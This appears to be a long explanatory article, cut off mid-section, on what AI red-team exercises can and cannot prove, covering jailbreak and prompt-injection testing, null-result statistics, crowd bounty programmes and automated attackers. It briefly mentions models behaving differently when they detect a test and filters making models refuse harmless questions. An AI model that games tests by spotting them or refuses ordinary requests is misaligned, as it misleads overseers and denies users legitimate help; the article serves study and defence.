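# The limits of red teaming AI systems: skill, coverage, internal blind spots and results that expire

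## What a red team exercise is and what its result can show

A red team exercise is a bounded effort in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws in a system, so that its owner can fix them before anyone exploits them. Armies and computer security specialists used the method for decades before AI developers adopted it. The *target* is the model or system under test, in a stated version and configuration. In AI, it is usually a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to what people type) or a product built around one. The testers try to get the target to do something it should not, such as leak private data or explain how to commit a crime.

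In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) date the company's use of outside red teams to the 2022 launch of its image generator, DALL-E 2. Many AI companies now run their own exercises, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers often use the results to help judge how much risk remains once their safeguards are in place. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action, such as a filter, or training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests.

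### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the concept to this game. The phrase seems to be younger. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace its formal use to the American military of the 1960s, which used a red team to model the Soviet Union's behaviour.

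In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, began to use red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. In its landmark 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, about 30 NSA specialists could use laptops from local stores and software from the internet, and could attack only unclassified government systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. The work took them less than three months. The team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces and got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control (Martelle, 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*). The exercise led the department to set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998.

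That exercise had named enemies and a fixed set of tools, but the military also used the phrase more loosely. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, applies the term "red team" to stand-in adversaries, devil's advocates who criticise an organisation's plans, and boards of outsiders who offer independent judgment.

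AI policy at first borrowed the security meaning. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by teams that adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used similar wording, but its list of flaws went beyond security to include discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The government later rescinded the order, but the broader usage continued. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how companies promote new products as red-teamed, which reassures customers, officials and investors.

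Red teaming came to cover more kinds of flaws but fewer methods. Researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2024), left that year's DEF CON hacker conference with the impression that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for typing adversarial prompts (inputs) into a language model. This usage implicitly excluded attacks on the software around the model, which a security engineer would think of first. Majumdar and colleagues regret the change, since a red team in the older sense would also have questioned whether the plan for the system made sense before anyone built it. Feffer and colleagues compared six published AI red-teaming exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success.

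### One exercise, step by step

In an invented example, a furniture retailer is about to put an AI assistant on its website. The assistant is a language model from an outside supplier, with instructions from the retailer. It can look up orders, read emails from customers, and refund up to 100 dollars without human approval. The model's training leads it to refuse improper requests, and a filter checks its replies for personal data.

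The retailer begins with a *threat model*, a statement of which attackers, aims, means and access the exercise assumes. It chooses a dishonest customer with an ordinary account who wants either an undeserved refund or another customer's home address. This attacker can use the chat window and email but can't get into the company's servers. The exercise excludes rogue employees. It also excludes cases where the assistant misinforms an honest customer about the returns policy, though these may well happen more often. CSET compares the choice to a bank testing its own vault. A bank that fears burglars may give its red team lockpicks and rope, while one that fears con artists may provide personnel files, and a team with the wrong kit can leave the bank falsely confident. This step is easy to neglect. Members of the Defense Science Board task force remarked that they rarely got a clear statement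 of the objective on the red teams they had served on.

Then the retailer picks its testers: one of its own engineers, a former refund fraud investigator, and an outside specialist in attacks on language models. The specialist has experience with *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads (here, an email) to divert it from its user's task. The retailer could instead have recruited a crowd of casual testers or had another language model write the attacks. Feffer and colleagues found both arrangements among the six exercises they studied.

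What the testers can learn depends on their access. Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off between testing early and testing the released product. Tests on an early model without safeguards can show the underlying risk while there is still time to act on it, but that model behaves differently from the eventual product, and the findings may be obsolete by release. Tests on the released product give the most accurate picture, but real users already have it by then. The retailer compromises by giving its team the complete assistant shortly before launch, on a private copy of the website stocked with made-up customers.

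It allows five working days. A deadline affects where people look as well as for how long. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Over the five days, the retailer's team holds 400 conversations with the assistant. The testers adapt their approach to its replies and log each conversation, noting what they were looking for and how serious the outcome looks.

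Someone then has to decide which of the 400 count as failures. This is hard because a language model's replies vary at random and people disagree about what is harmful. The organisers of a contest at DEF CON in 2024 defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation. Entrants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. CSET reports that human judges worked through the submissions all weekend. Automated judging is much quicker, but its quality is often unknown. A CSET survey of 23 red teaming resources found that more than half of the tools that run tests use AI judges, and that their documentation doesn't discuss how reliable those judges are.

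The retailer's reviewers read everything by hand and confirm that the assistant gave out a stranger's address in three conversations and never paid an improper refund. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or of goals on which an attack succeeded. Here it is 0.75 percent of conversations but 50 percent of goals, because the testers achieved one of their two, so a rate means little unless its unit is given.

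The testers' report sets out the three conversations and gives a probable cause and a severity rating for each. Engineers trace the leak to the order lookup, which let the assistant open any customer's record. They restrict the lookup to the logged-in customer's record. In the retest, the testers repeat the three conversations, try variations on them, and check that the assistant can still tell an honest customer when the sofa will arrive. Majumdar and colleagues consider an exercise merely performative if nobody tracks the problems it finds, fixes them and verifies the fixes.

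Developers can also turn a red team's findings into automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 write more prompts like the ones its testers had used. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused requests that broke policy or adequately rewrote them before generating an image.

### Benchmarks, elicitation and audits

People often confuse red teaming with other kinds of test that developers run. A *benchmark* gives every system the same set of tasks so that their results can be compared. A red team can adapt to the system it is testing, which Bengio and colleagues consider a key advantage. If the retailer had run a standard list of hostile prompts, it would have learned how its assistant compares with others on that list, but probably nothing about its own order lookup. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated attacks,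 in which a program sends thousands of prepared attacks to a model, are hard to tell from a benchmark.

*Capability elicitation* means finding out what a model can do, usually with as much help and as few obstacles as possible. An elicitation test might measure how well the retailer's model, with every safeguard off, can work out a customer's identity from fragments of an order. The red team tests whether an outsider can get the assistant to do this with the safeguards on. CSET (2025) observes that people often use "capability elicitation" and "red teaming" interchangeably. This matters because the results can differ, since safeguards may stop a highly capable model from doing the harm in question, and a model without safeguards may be too weak to do it.

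An *audit* is a formal review of a system's performance or of an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures. An auditor might find the retailer's data protection paperwork in order even though the lookup was open to every customer. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the security literature that people who treat a red team as an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. That seems right for the retailer's engineers, who will say more about a weak spot if they expect help with it than if they expect it to count against them.

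### What a success proves and a null result does not

The three addresses leaked during the retailer's week of testing prove that the assistant, in that configuration, could leak addresses. One leak would have been enough to prove this, however many other conversations went well. The absence of improper refunds is a *null result*, the outcome of an exercise, or part of one, that finds no flaw. It proves only that these testers, with this access and this much time, found no way to get an undeserved refund. A way may still exist, because the testers held 400 conversations, and the claim that no way exists covers every conversation anyone could ever have with the assistant.

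CSET advises readers to treat a red team result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, not as an assurance of safety. Bengio and colleagues caution that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when a team has little access or few resources.

Even when an attack appears to succeed, the judge may have misread the reply, or the flaw may be trivial. Proving that the assistant can leak an address also doesn't show how often it will do so.

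A null result is also evidence, and its strength depends on what the same team would have found if the flaw had been there. Kaur (2026) illustrates this with invented rates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a testing campaign draws harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A null result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable system as from an unsafe one, so it cuts the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of acceptable ones, a null result cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.5. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is the same in both cases, but the second campaign barely distinguishes between the two kinds of system.

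To estimate such rates, testers need a *positive control*, a reference system they know has the flaw. The retailer could plant a refund flaw in a copy of its assistant and see whether a similar team finds it. Kaur, who works at the vendor APIsec's research lab, writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

A reader can interpret a null result only if the report on it contains certain facts. The list below combines Kaur's reporting template with the questions that Feffer and colleagues drew up for organisers:

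- the exact target, with its version, its configuration, the safeguards in force and the dates of the test;
- the threat model, including the attackers and harms that the exercise left out;
- the testers' number, expertise and incentives, and whether they work for the developer;
- their access, tools and instructions;
- the time and computing power they used, and the number of independent attempts they made;
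- the rule for what counted as a failure, and who or what applied it;
- the team's success rate against a positive control, and an estimate of how often the same method succeeds against an acceptable system.

The count of attempts is easy to inflate. Kaur counts a hundred messages as one attempt if the tester based each message on the last reply. By that rule, the retailer's 400 conversations would count as three attempts, or one if the testers shared notes. Developers often leave out even the simplest figures. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. With those numbers, a statistician can put an upper bound on how often a system fails on inputs like the ones tried, but not on other kinds.

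Full reporting makes a null result interpretable, but four limits remain. A more skilled attacker may succeed where the testers failed. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant ways a system can fail that an exercise has examined, and it is never complete because no team can try everything. A developer's own testers may share the assumptions that led to a flaw, and so overlook it. The result also expires, because developers change their systems and attackers learn new methods after the test.

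## Four views of what a red team result is worth

Most people who write about red teaming would accept these limits, but they disagree about how much a result is worth despite them. Their views fall into four rough groups. Developers tend to treat a hard exercise as evidence that a system is safe enough to release. Many policy researchers reply that an exercise can find flaws but can't prove that none remain. Critics of current practice think most exercises are too vague and too narrow to support a decision. Some developers expect automation to remove the limits that come from relying on human testers. The groups overlap, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic act on more than one view.

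### The case for exercises as evidence of safety

The most direct way to test a safeguard is to pay skilled people to try to get past it. If they fail, a criminal with similar skills and time would probably fail too. If they succeed, the developer can repair the flaw and ask them to try again, and after a few rounds the remaining flaws should be harder to find. Developers also stack several safeguards, so no single one has to be perfect. An attacker who gets past a model's refusal training may still be stopped by a filter. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence in depth, and they report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though still fairly often. Developers can also point to the growing number of hours that experts need to break some safeguards.

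Developers have written this reasoning into their *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that set out how they will handle the most serious risks from their models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks commonly require developers to test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards and to analyze the remaining risk afterwards. Red teaming often informs that analysis.

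Developers publish the results in a *system card*, which describes a model and the tests they ran before releasing it. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which has some safeguards relaxed. In the main red team claim, which concerns help with cyberattacks, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1.

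"Critical" is the top level of Anthropic's own draft scale. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The claim about Fable 5.1 therefore does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks.

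Four groups of testers supplied the evidence for the claim:

| Tester | Effort | Result, as Anthropic reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no complete attack program written with Fable 5.1 alone, but 11 candidate breaks |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
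| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working attack programs, and useful answers to 2 of the 200 questions |
| Anthropic | An automated attacker with up to 400 calls to the model per session | About as robust as the previous version, Fable 5 |

A *universal jailbreak* is one that works across many kinds of request. Trajectory Labs found none, but whether it found any lesser jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of the 11 possible jailbreaks and concluded that its policy allowed the requests. In four of those sessions, the testers got a working attack program with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well on their own, but the card's section on this testing reports no experiment to check that. Whether it is true matters because a real attacker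 can also use two models.

The card supports a modest claim fairly well. Several teams tried, and Anthropic discloses roughly how much effort most of them made and what they achieved. It also says it does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust. But 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and a determined group could spend far longer. The section also reports no positive control for the outside teams, so a reader can't tell how surprising their failure was.

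### The case against treating a result as a certificate

A company that announces it will red team a model for safety is promising to measure the model's safety, but its audience often takes this as a promise that the model will be safe. CSET describes this confusion in its account of a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and industry. In its summary, red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it." Any improvement comes from fixing the problems found, which is separate work and may not happen.

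The measurement also depends on the company's guesses about what harm its model might do. Before an exercise, the company recruits testers and writes scenarios to match those guesses, so a harm that nobody predicted may go untested. The harm may also depend on something outside the model. How much a chatbot helps a hacker, for instance, depends partly on how well defended the victim's network is, and CSET points out that testing the chatbot alone can't reveal that.

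Bengio and colleagues add that results can vary considerably with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. They cite research that casts doubt on whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. They also report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in an exercise may not carry over.

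Some developers have also been cautious about red teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that Anthropic once called it a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for automated, quantitative tests.

None of these writers wants fewer red team exercises. CSET suggests that companies testing a model's safeguards also attack a copy without them. If testers easily get harmful output from the unprotected copy but can't get it from the protected one, the safeguards probably had some effect. If they struggle with both, the safeguards may explain little of the difficulty. The workshop's participants also wanted companies to disclose more about their testing, partly so that outsiders could compare the quality of exercises on different systems.

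In principle, this position hardly conflicts with the Fable 5.1 card, which doesn't claim to certify anything. The two conflict when a developer has to decide whether to release a model. That decision is usually yes or no, so the developer has to treat a hedged finding as good enough. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

### The charge of security theater

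Security specialists use the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied the term to AI red teaming in 2024. They collected public reports on six exercises. Five tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was a public event at DEF CON where visitors attacked models from several developers. They also sorted 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks by type of risk and method of attack.

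The six exercises differed so much that a reader could learn very little from the shared name. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the reports mentioned six or seven months of testing before release. Some organisers ran a single round, and others used early results to decide where to look next. Only three of the six teams published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, though one of them released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Every exercise found problems, and none led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems adequately.

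Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, which people define differently. Just 19 dealt only with harms that the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. The researchers thought this balance was wrong, partly because efforts to suppress disputed content had made some models refuse harmless questions.

The charge is narrower than the phrase suggests. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they found that all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object to the use of red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries. If a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without disclosing what it tested or repaired, the announcement works as a stamp of approval. At the time, companies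 with red teaming experience were also asking for clearer rules, in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes up the charge and offers a political explanation. A company can talk about red teaming to acknowledge a danger while showing that it is already dealing with it. The people the system may affect know too little about the tests to point out that one is missing or badly designed.

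Two other critiques from 2025 deal with how companies organise red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues argue that it starts too late and should cover seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. Such a team at the furniture retailer might have asked why the assistant needed every customer's record before anyone built the lookup. Majumdar and colleagues also note that most testing is in English and that few employees who do it know much about law, ethics or the societies in which people will use the system.

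*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is based on 26 interviews and observation at three public red teaming events. They found that organisers usually gather critical thinkers, give them access to a model, ask them to make it misbehave and then analyse the results. Members of the public can take part only after a company has built the system, so they have no say in its purpose or in what counts as misbehaviour. The report also draws on older research into how ordinary working routines contributed to disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Testers who only type prompts into a finished model are unlikely to notice such routines.

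These two critiques are not fully independent. Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, the non-profit that produced the interview study with the research institute Data & Society.

Even a successful attack may be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. The testers don't find out whether anyone could use the content, and they rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a web search. Without that comparison, a red team can show that a model gives out dangerous instructions, but not whether the model makes anyone more able to cause harm.

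Practice has improved since the 2024 survey, at least in places. The Fable 5.1 card names its outside testers, gives figures for their effort and describes their partial successes. Anthropic's severity scale compares a jailbreak with the tools that attackers already have, which partly supplies the missing baseline. The organisational criticism has weakened less, because in the card's red team section the testers attack a model that Anthropic has already built, and Anthropic decides which of their findings count.

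### The case for automation

Many of the faults listed in the survey come from testers having too little time. A crowd tester with 40 minutes will go for whatever harm is easiest to produce, and an expert can't start over each time a developer changes a filter. A program can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them after every change. It can also save every attack that has worked and try it on the next model.

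OpenAI has gone far in this direction and has built an automated red teamer called GPT-Red. Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, "intensive automated red-teaming" found universal jailbreaks, and the company improved its safeguards to cover them. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier periods of testing to check that its safeguards still blocked them, which software engineers call *regression testing*. It then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

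OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5 percent. These results are good evidence that Astra resists attacks like those in the tests, but they can't show how it would respond to an attack that neither OpenAI's staff nor its programs have found.

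OpenAI's account of Astra mentions internal and external jailbreak testing as well as automated testing. Anthropic also combined human and automated testing for Fable 5.1. Neither company claims in its documents that automation can lift the limits of human testing, which is the strong form of this view.

### Where the views agree

All four camps accept that a flaw testers can reproduce is a real finding, and that no exercise can prove a general-purpose model free of flaws. They also treat red teaming as one method among several, and none defends an exercise whose findings lead to no repairs. Even Feffer and colleagues, who made the harshest charge, call red teaming necessary but perhaps insufficient.

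### Where they part

**Does a result measure the system or the team?** *Security practices in AI development* holds that red team results depend heavily on the people who produce them. Kaur makes a similar point about failure rates, which depend on the attack method, the threat model, the scoring rule and how the testers drew their sample, as well as the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* therefore examines when an attack success rate can count as a measurement of safety.

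A developer can reply that it tests every model the same way. Anthropic ran the same automated attacker eight times against each of four models, so any consistent difference probably comes from the models and their safeguards. This is a good way to find out which model best resists that attacker, but it doesn't show how any of them would do against a better one.

**Can anyone estimate the flaws that testers did not find?** Kaur argues that this is possible for common failures but not for very rare ones. Imagine a tester who sends a model *n* separate prompts and sees no failure. The tester wants to know whether the model fails on a share *p* of such prompts or on some smaller share *rp*, where *r* lies between 0 and 1. The null result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

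[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the lower rate is half the higher rate, *p*, and *n* is 520, the number of harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set. If *p* is 1 percent, a null result cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher one. If *p* is 0.1 percent, a null result cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.3. A failure that rare could easily be missed in 520 attempts, so its absence is weak evidence.

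As failures get rarer, testers need proportionally more prompts. To cut the odds tenfold, a tester needs 458 prompts if the failure rate *p* is 1 percent and about 46,000 if it is 0.01 percent. If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a null result can't halve the odds once *p* falls below roughly 1 in 70,000. A rate that low could still matter for a harm such as help with a biological weapon. Kaur concludes that developers who suspect they are in this range should stop asking for bigger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

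The formula also treats the prompts as independent, although test sets often contain many variations on one template. A set of 520 prompts in families of ten may be worth only about 270 independent prompts if the replies within each family are even mildly correlated. The formula also covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary conversations, and real attacks may look more like the test sets. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

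**Does automation remove the limits?** Automation makes large samples easier to collect, but a program that sends 100,000 variations on a few ideas has still tested only those ideas, and it may miss what its makers overlooked. Feffer and colleagues noticed this in exercises where one language model attacked another. The organisers used a second program to detect offensive replies, and they had trained it on existing datasets that covered only certain kinds of offence.

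Automated attackers that adapt to the target's replies might do better than fixed lists of prompts. Kaur gives an invented example of a campaign that usually succeeds against unsafe systems and rarely against acceptable ones. A single null result from that campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts that find no sign of a once-in-a-thousand failure. For Kaur, the most important open question in the analysis is how well real adaptive attacks find very rare failures.

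**Do outsiders find what insiders miss?** Feffer and colleagues expected internal and external teams to make different recommendations. An internal team may never propose blocking a release because its employer wants to release the model, while an external team may propose it but has no power to enforce it. Some people hope to combine the advantages of both through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer.

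Evidence about what outsiders find is hard to interpret. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The episode is evidence that an outsider quickly found something extensive testing before launch had missed only if the hacker was right. The two sides would need a shared definition of a jailbreak before anyone could decide whether to count it.

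Automation also lets outsiders test more widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Fable 5.1 and two other Anthropic models with four families of automated attack. The study covered 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The study measured something different from the claim in Anthropic's card, because an attack could succeed by the study's standard and still fall far below "critical" on Anthropic's scale. A success would therefore not necessarily mean that Anthropic's testers had missed what they were looking for.

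A red team result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with an imaginary jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

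A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because attacks improve. The four attack programs in the Fable 5.1 test needed a second model, and the models available for that role keep getting better. A combination that took skilled testers a lot of manual work in September 2026 may take less a year later. OpenAI's regression tests check whether old attacks work on a new model, but a developer also has to find out whether new attacks work on a model already in use.

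## How far the result depends on the skill of the testers

The furniture retailer put three people on its red team because none of them could have done the whole job alone. The outside specialist knew how to jailbreak a language model but had never seen a case of refund fraud. The former investigator had seen many, and the engineer knew how the order lookup worked. Three jailbreak specialists might have spent the whole week on the model's refusal training and missed the leak in the order lookup.

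### Four kinds of skill

*Attack craft* is the ability to get a model past its safeguards. It exposes weak refusal training and filters, and a tester can be good at it without knowing anything about the harm being tested for. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to pure attack craft by paying people to make OpenAI models break simple rules, such as never to reveal a PIN.

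*Subject knowledge* helps a tester ask for the right thing and recognise it in the reply. Instructions for growing a virus that alarm a layperson may look useless to a virologist. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, point out that attackers have the same difficulty, since people without scientific training usually can't check what a model tells them. A lawyer would find other flaws. If the retailer's assistant politely told a customer that the shop owed nothing for a sofa that broke after two months, a tester who didn't know consumer law might not log the reply as a failure.

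Testers who don't know the subject may also write bad test questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines 160 questions from an earlier study that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. Of the ten questions about political activity, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy on a second reading, while seven were borderline and two were fine. The earlier study found that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against two OpenAI models, and treated this as a failure to enforce the policy.

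*Knowledge of the target* covers how the system fits together, what its safeguards look for and what broke the previous version. It helps testers find flaws in the connections between parts, like the retailer's order lookup. Testers can get it from the developer or build it up over repeated exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes both. Four private testing organisations worked on the models for more than a month, and OpenAI gave them live feedback from its safeguards that a real attacker wouldn't have. The company also likes to use the same testers for many launches so that they don't start from scratch each time. Testers who know the system probably find more flaws per week, but their results are harder to use as a forecast, because a criminal would know less about the system and might have much longer to attack it.

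The fourth kind is *language and culture*. A tester who grew up with a language may recognise a slur or a local scam that a translator would miss, and people who have experienced a harm can bring similar knowledge. There is much less evidence about this kind of skill. Majumdar and colleagues observed that most testing is in English, and all the testers Guo and colleagues hired were based in the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, mentions language once in the safeguards findings of its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It notes that a weaker monitoring model may not understand a language that the main model can use.

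Since few people have all four kinds of skill, organisers build teams that combine them. OpenAI describes the AISI group that attacked its biosecurity safeguards as a mix of people who knew attack techniques and people who knew biosecurity. Such a team can show a developer whether a well-staffed group could get dangerous help from its model, but not how far a lone biologist or hacker would get.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

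AISI's best-known figures come from tests of the biological safeguards on two systems, which leading developers released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a public attack and apply it to the first system, while an expert testing the second needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks and worked about equally well.

AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a table of passes and failures would have shown no difference between these two. But the time needed to find a jailbreak differed roughly 40-fold. AISI attributes such progress to some developers adding layers of monitoring and working harder to find and fix jailbreaks.

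The time the same team needs to get past a model's safeguards also depends on the kind of misuse it tests. AISI often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse, even from the same model, so a developer that reports only the hours for biology is reporting its best result. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were especially hard to protect because their users can remove the safeguards.

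AISI had listed no second trends report on its website by 25 November 2026, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 contains a newer result. AISI tested the model's safeguards in several rounds before its July 2026 launch. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and these did not seem to reduce the model's ability. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

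These hours don't continue the earlier trend. They concern cyberattacks, which developers have generally defended less heavily than biology. The team also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the safeguards. An outsider would probably have needed longer, but no published test shows how much longer.

### What paid crowds achieved

AISI uses a small expert team, while Anthropic tried a much larger group. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had trained filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, some of them experienced red teamers, through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with freelance hackers. Participants tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the filters to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and based each payment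 on how many questions the participant got the model to answer.

No participant got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the best participant got six answered. One report at first seemed to show a better result, but it relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the filters rather than a weakness in the filters themselves.

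The paper's subtitle refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". Sharma and colleagues estimated the total from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Divided equally among the 405 participants, that is less than 12 hours each. People in their first 12 hours will try many of the same ideas, while one expert with 4,720 hours could follow up on every partial success. The programme is therefore good evidence that the filters resist a short attempt by a motivated freelancer, but much weaker evidence that they would resist a group working on one attack for months.

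The filters in this test were also stricter than a company would want in a product, and they refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version for a different model, so the crowd's hours of testing are not direct evidence about it. The lighter version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone.

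Guo and colleagues hired a less specialised crowd of 127 remote workers, whose qualifications ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD. About half had a bachelor's degree. The workers attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version with extra training to put its operator's instructions above a user's, and that version with a second model checking its replies. Each worker got ten assignments, each pairing one system with one of 19 kinds of task. A program checked whether the target had broken its rule, so nobody had to judge what was harmful.

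The bounty for each pairing was 30 dollars for every worker assigned to it, usually 510 dollars in all, and the workers who succeeded split it. Success on a hard task therefore paid well, because few people split the money, and workers had no reason to share tricks with each other.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
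| With extra training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With extra training and a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The extra training clearly helped. Similar testers tried harder against the retrained model but succeeded about a third as often. The tasks, pay and grading were the same, so the drop is hard to explain by anything except the change in the model.

The 11.7 percent is less informative on its own, because it is an average over everyone. The average would be about the same whether every worker had roughly a one-in-nine chance on each task, or a tenth of the workers almost always succeeded and the rest almost never did. The second case is far worse for security, because anyone as skilled as that tenth could break the model at will, while in the first an attacker would need some luck or patience. Readers need each tester's results to tell which case applies. Anthropic's programme reported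 its best participant's results, which are closer to what a developer needs to know about a determined attacker.

Guo and colleagues designed the bounty to discourage sharing because they wanted to measure individuals, but attackers outside an experiment can share freely. Once one capable person posts a working jailbreak, thousands of people with no skill at attacking models can use it, as in AISI's 10-minute test.

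### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

None of these tests varied the testers' skill while keeping the target the same. That is difficult with people because there is no good scale for red-teaming skill. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did it with language models as the attackers. They removed the safety training that would have made 22 models refuse the job, then tested them against 29 targets, making more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

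Each attacker used four methods that imitate how people attack chatbots. It had 50 harmful requests from a standard set and up to 25 attempts at each. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

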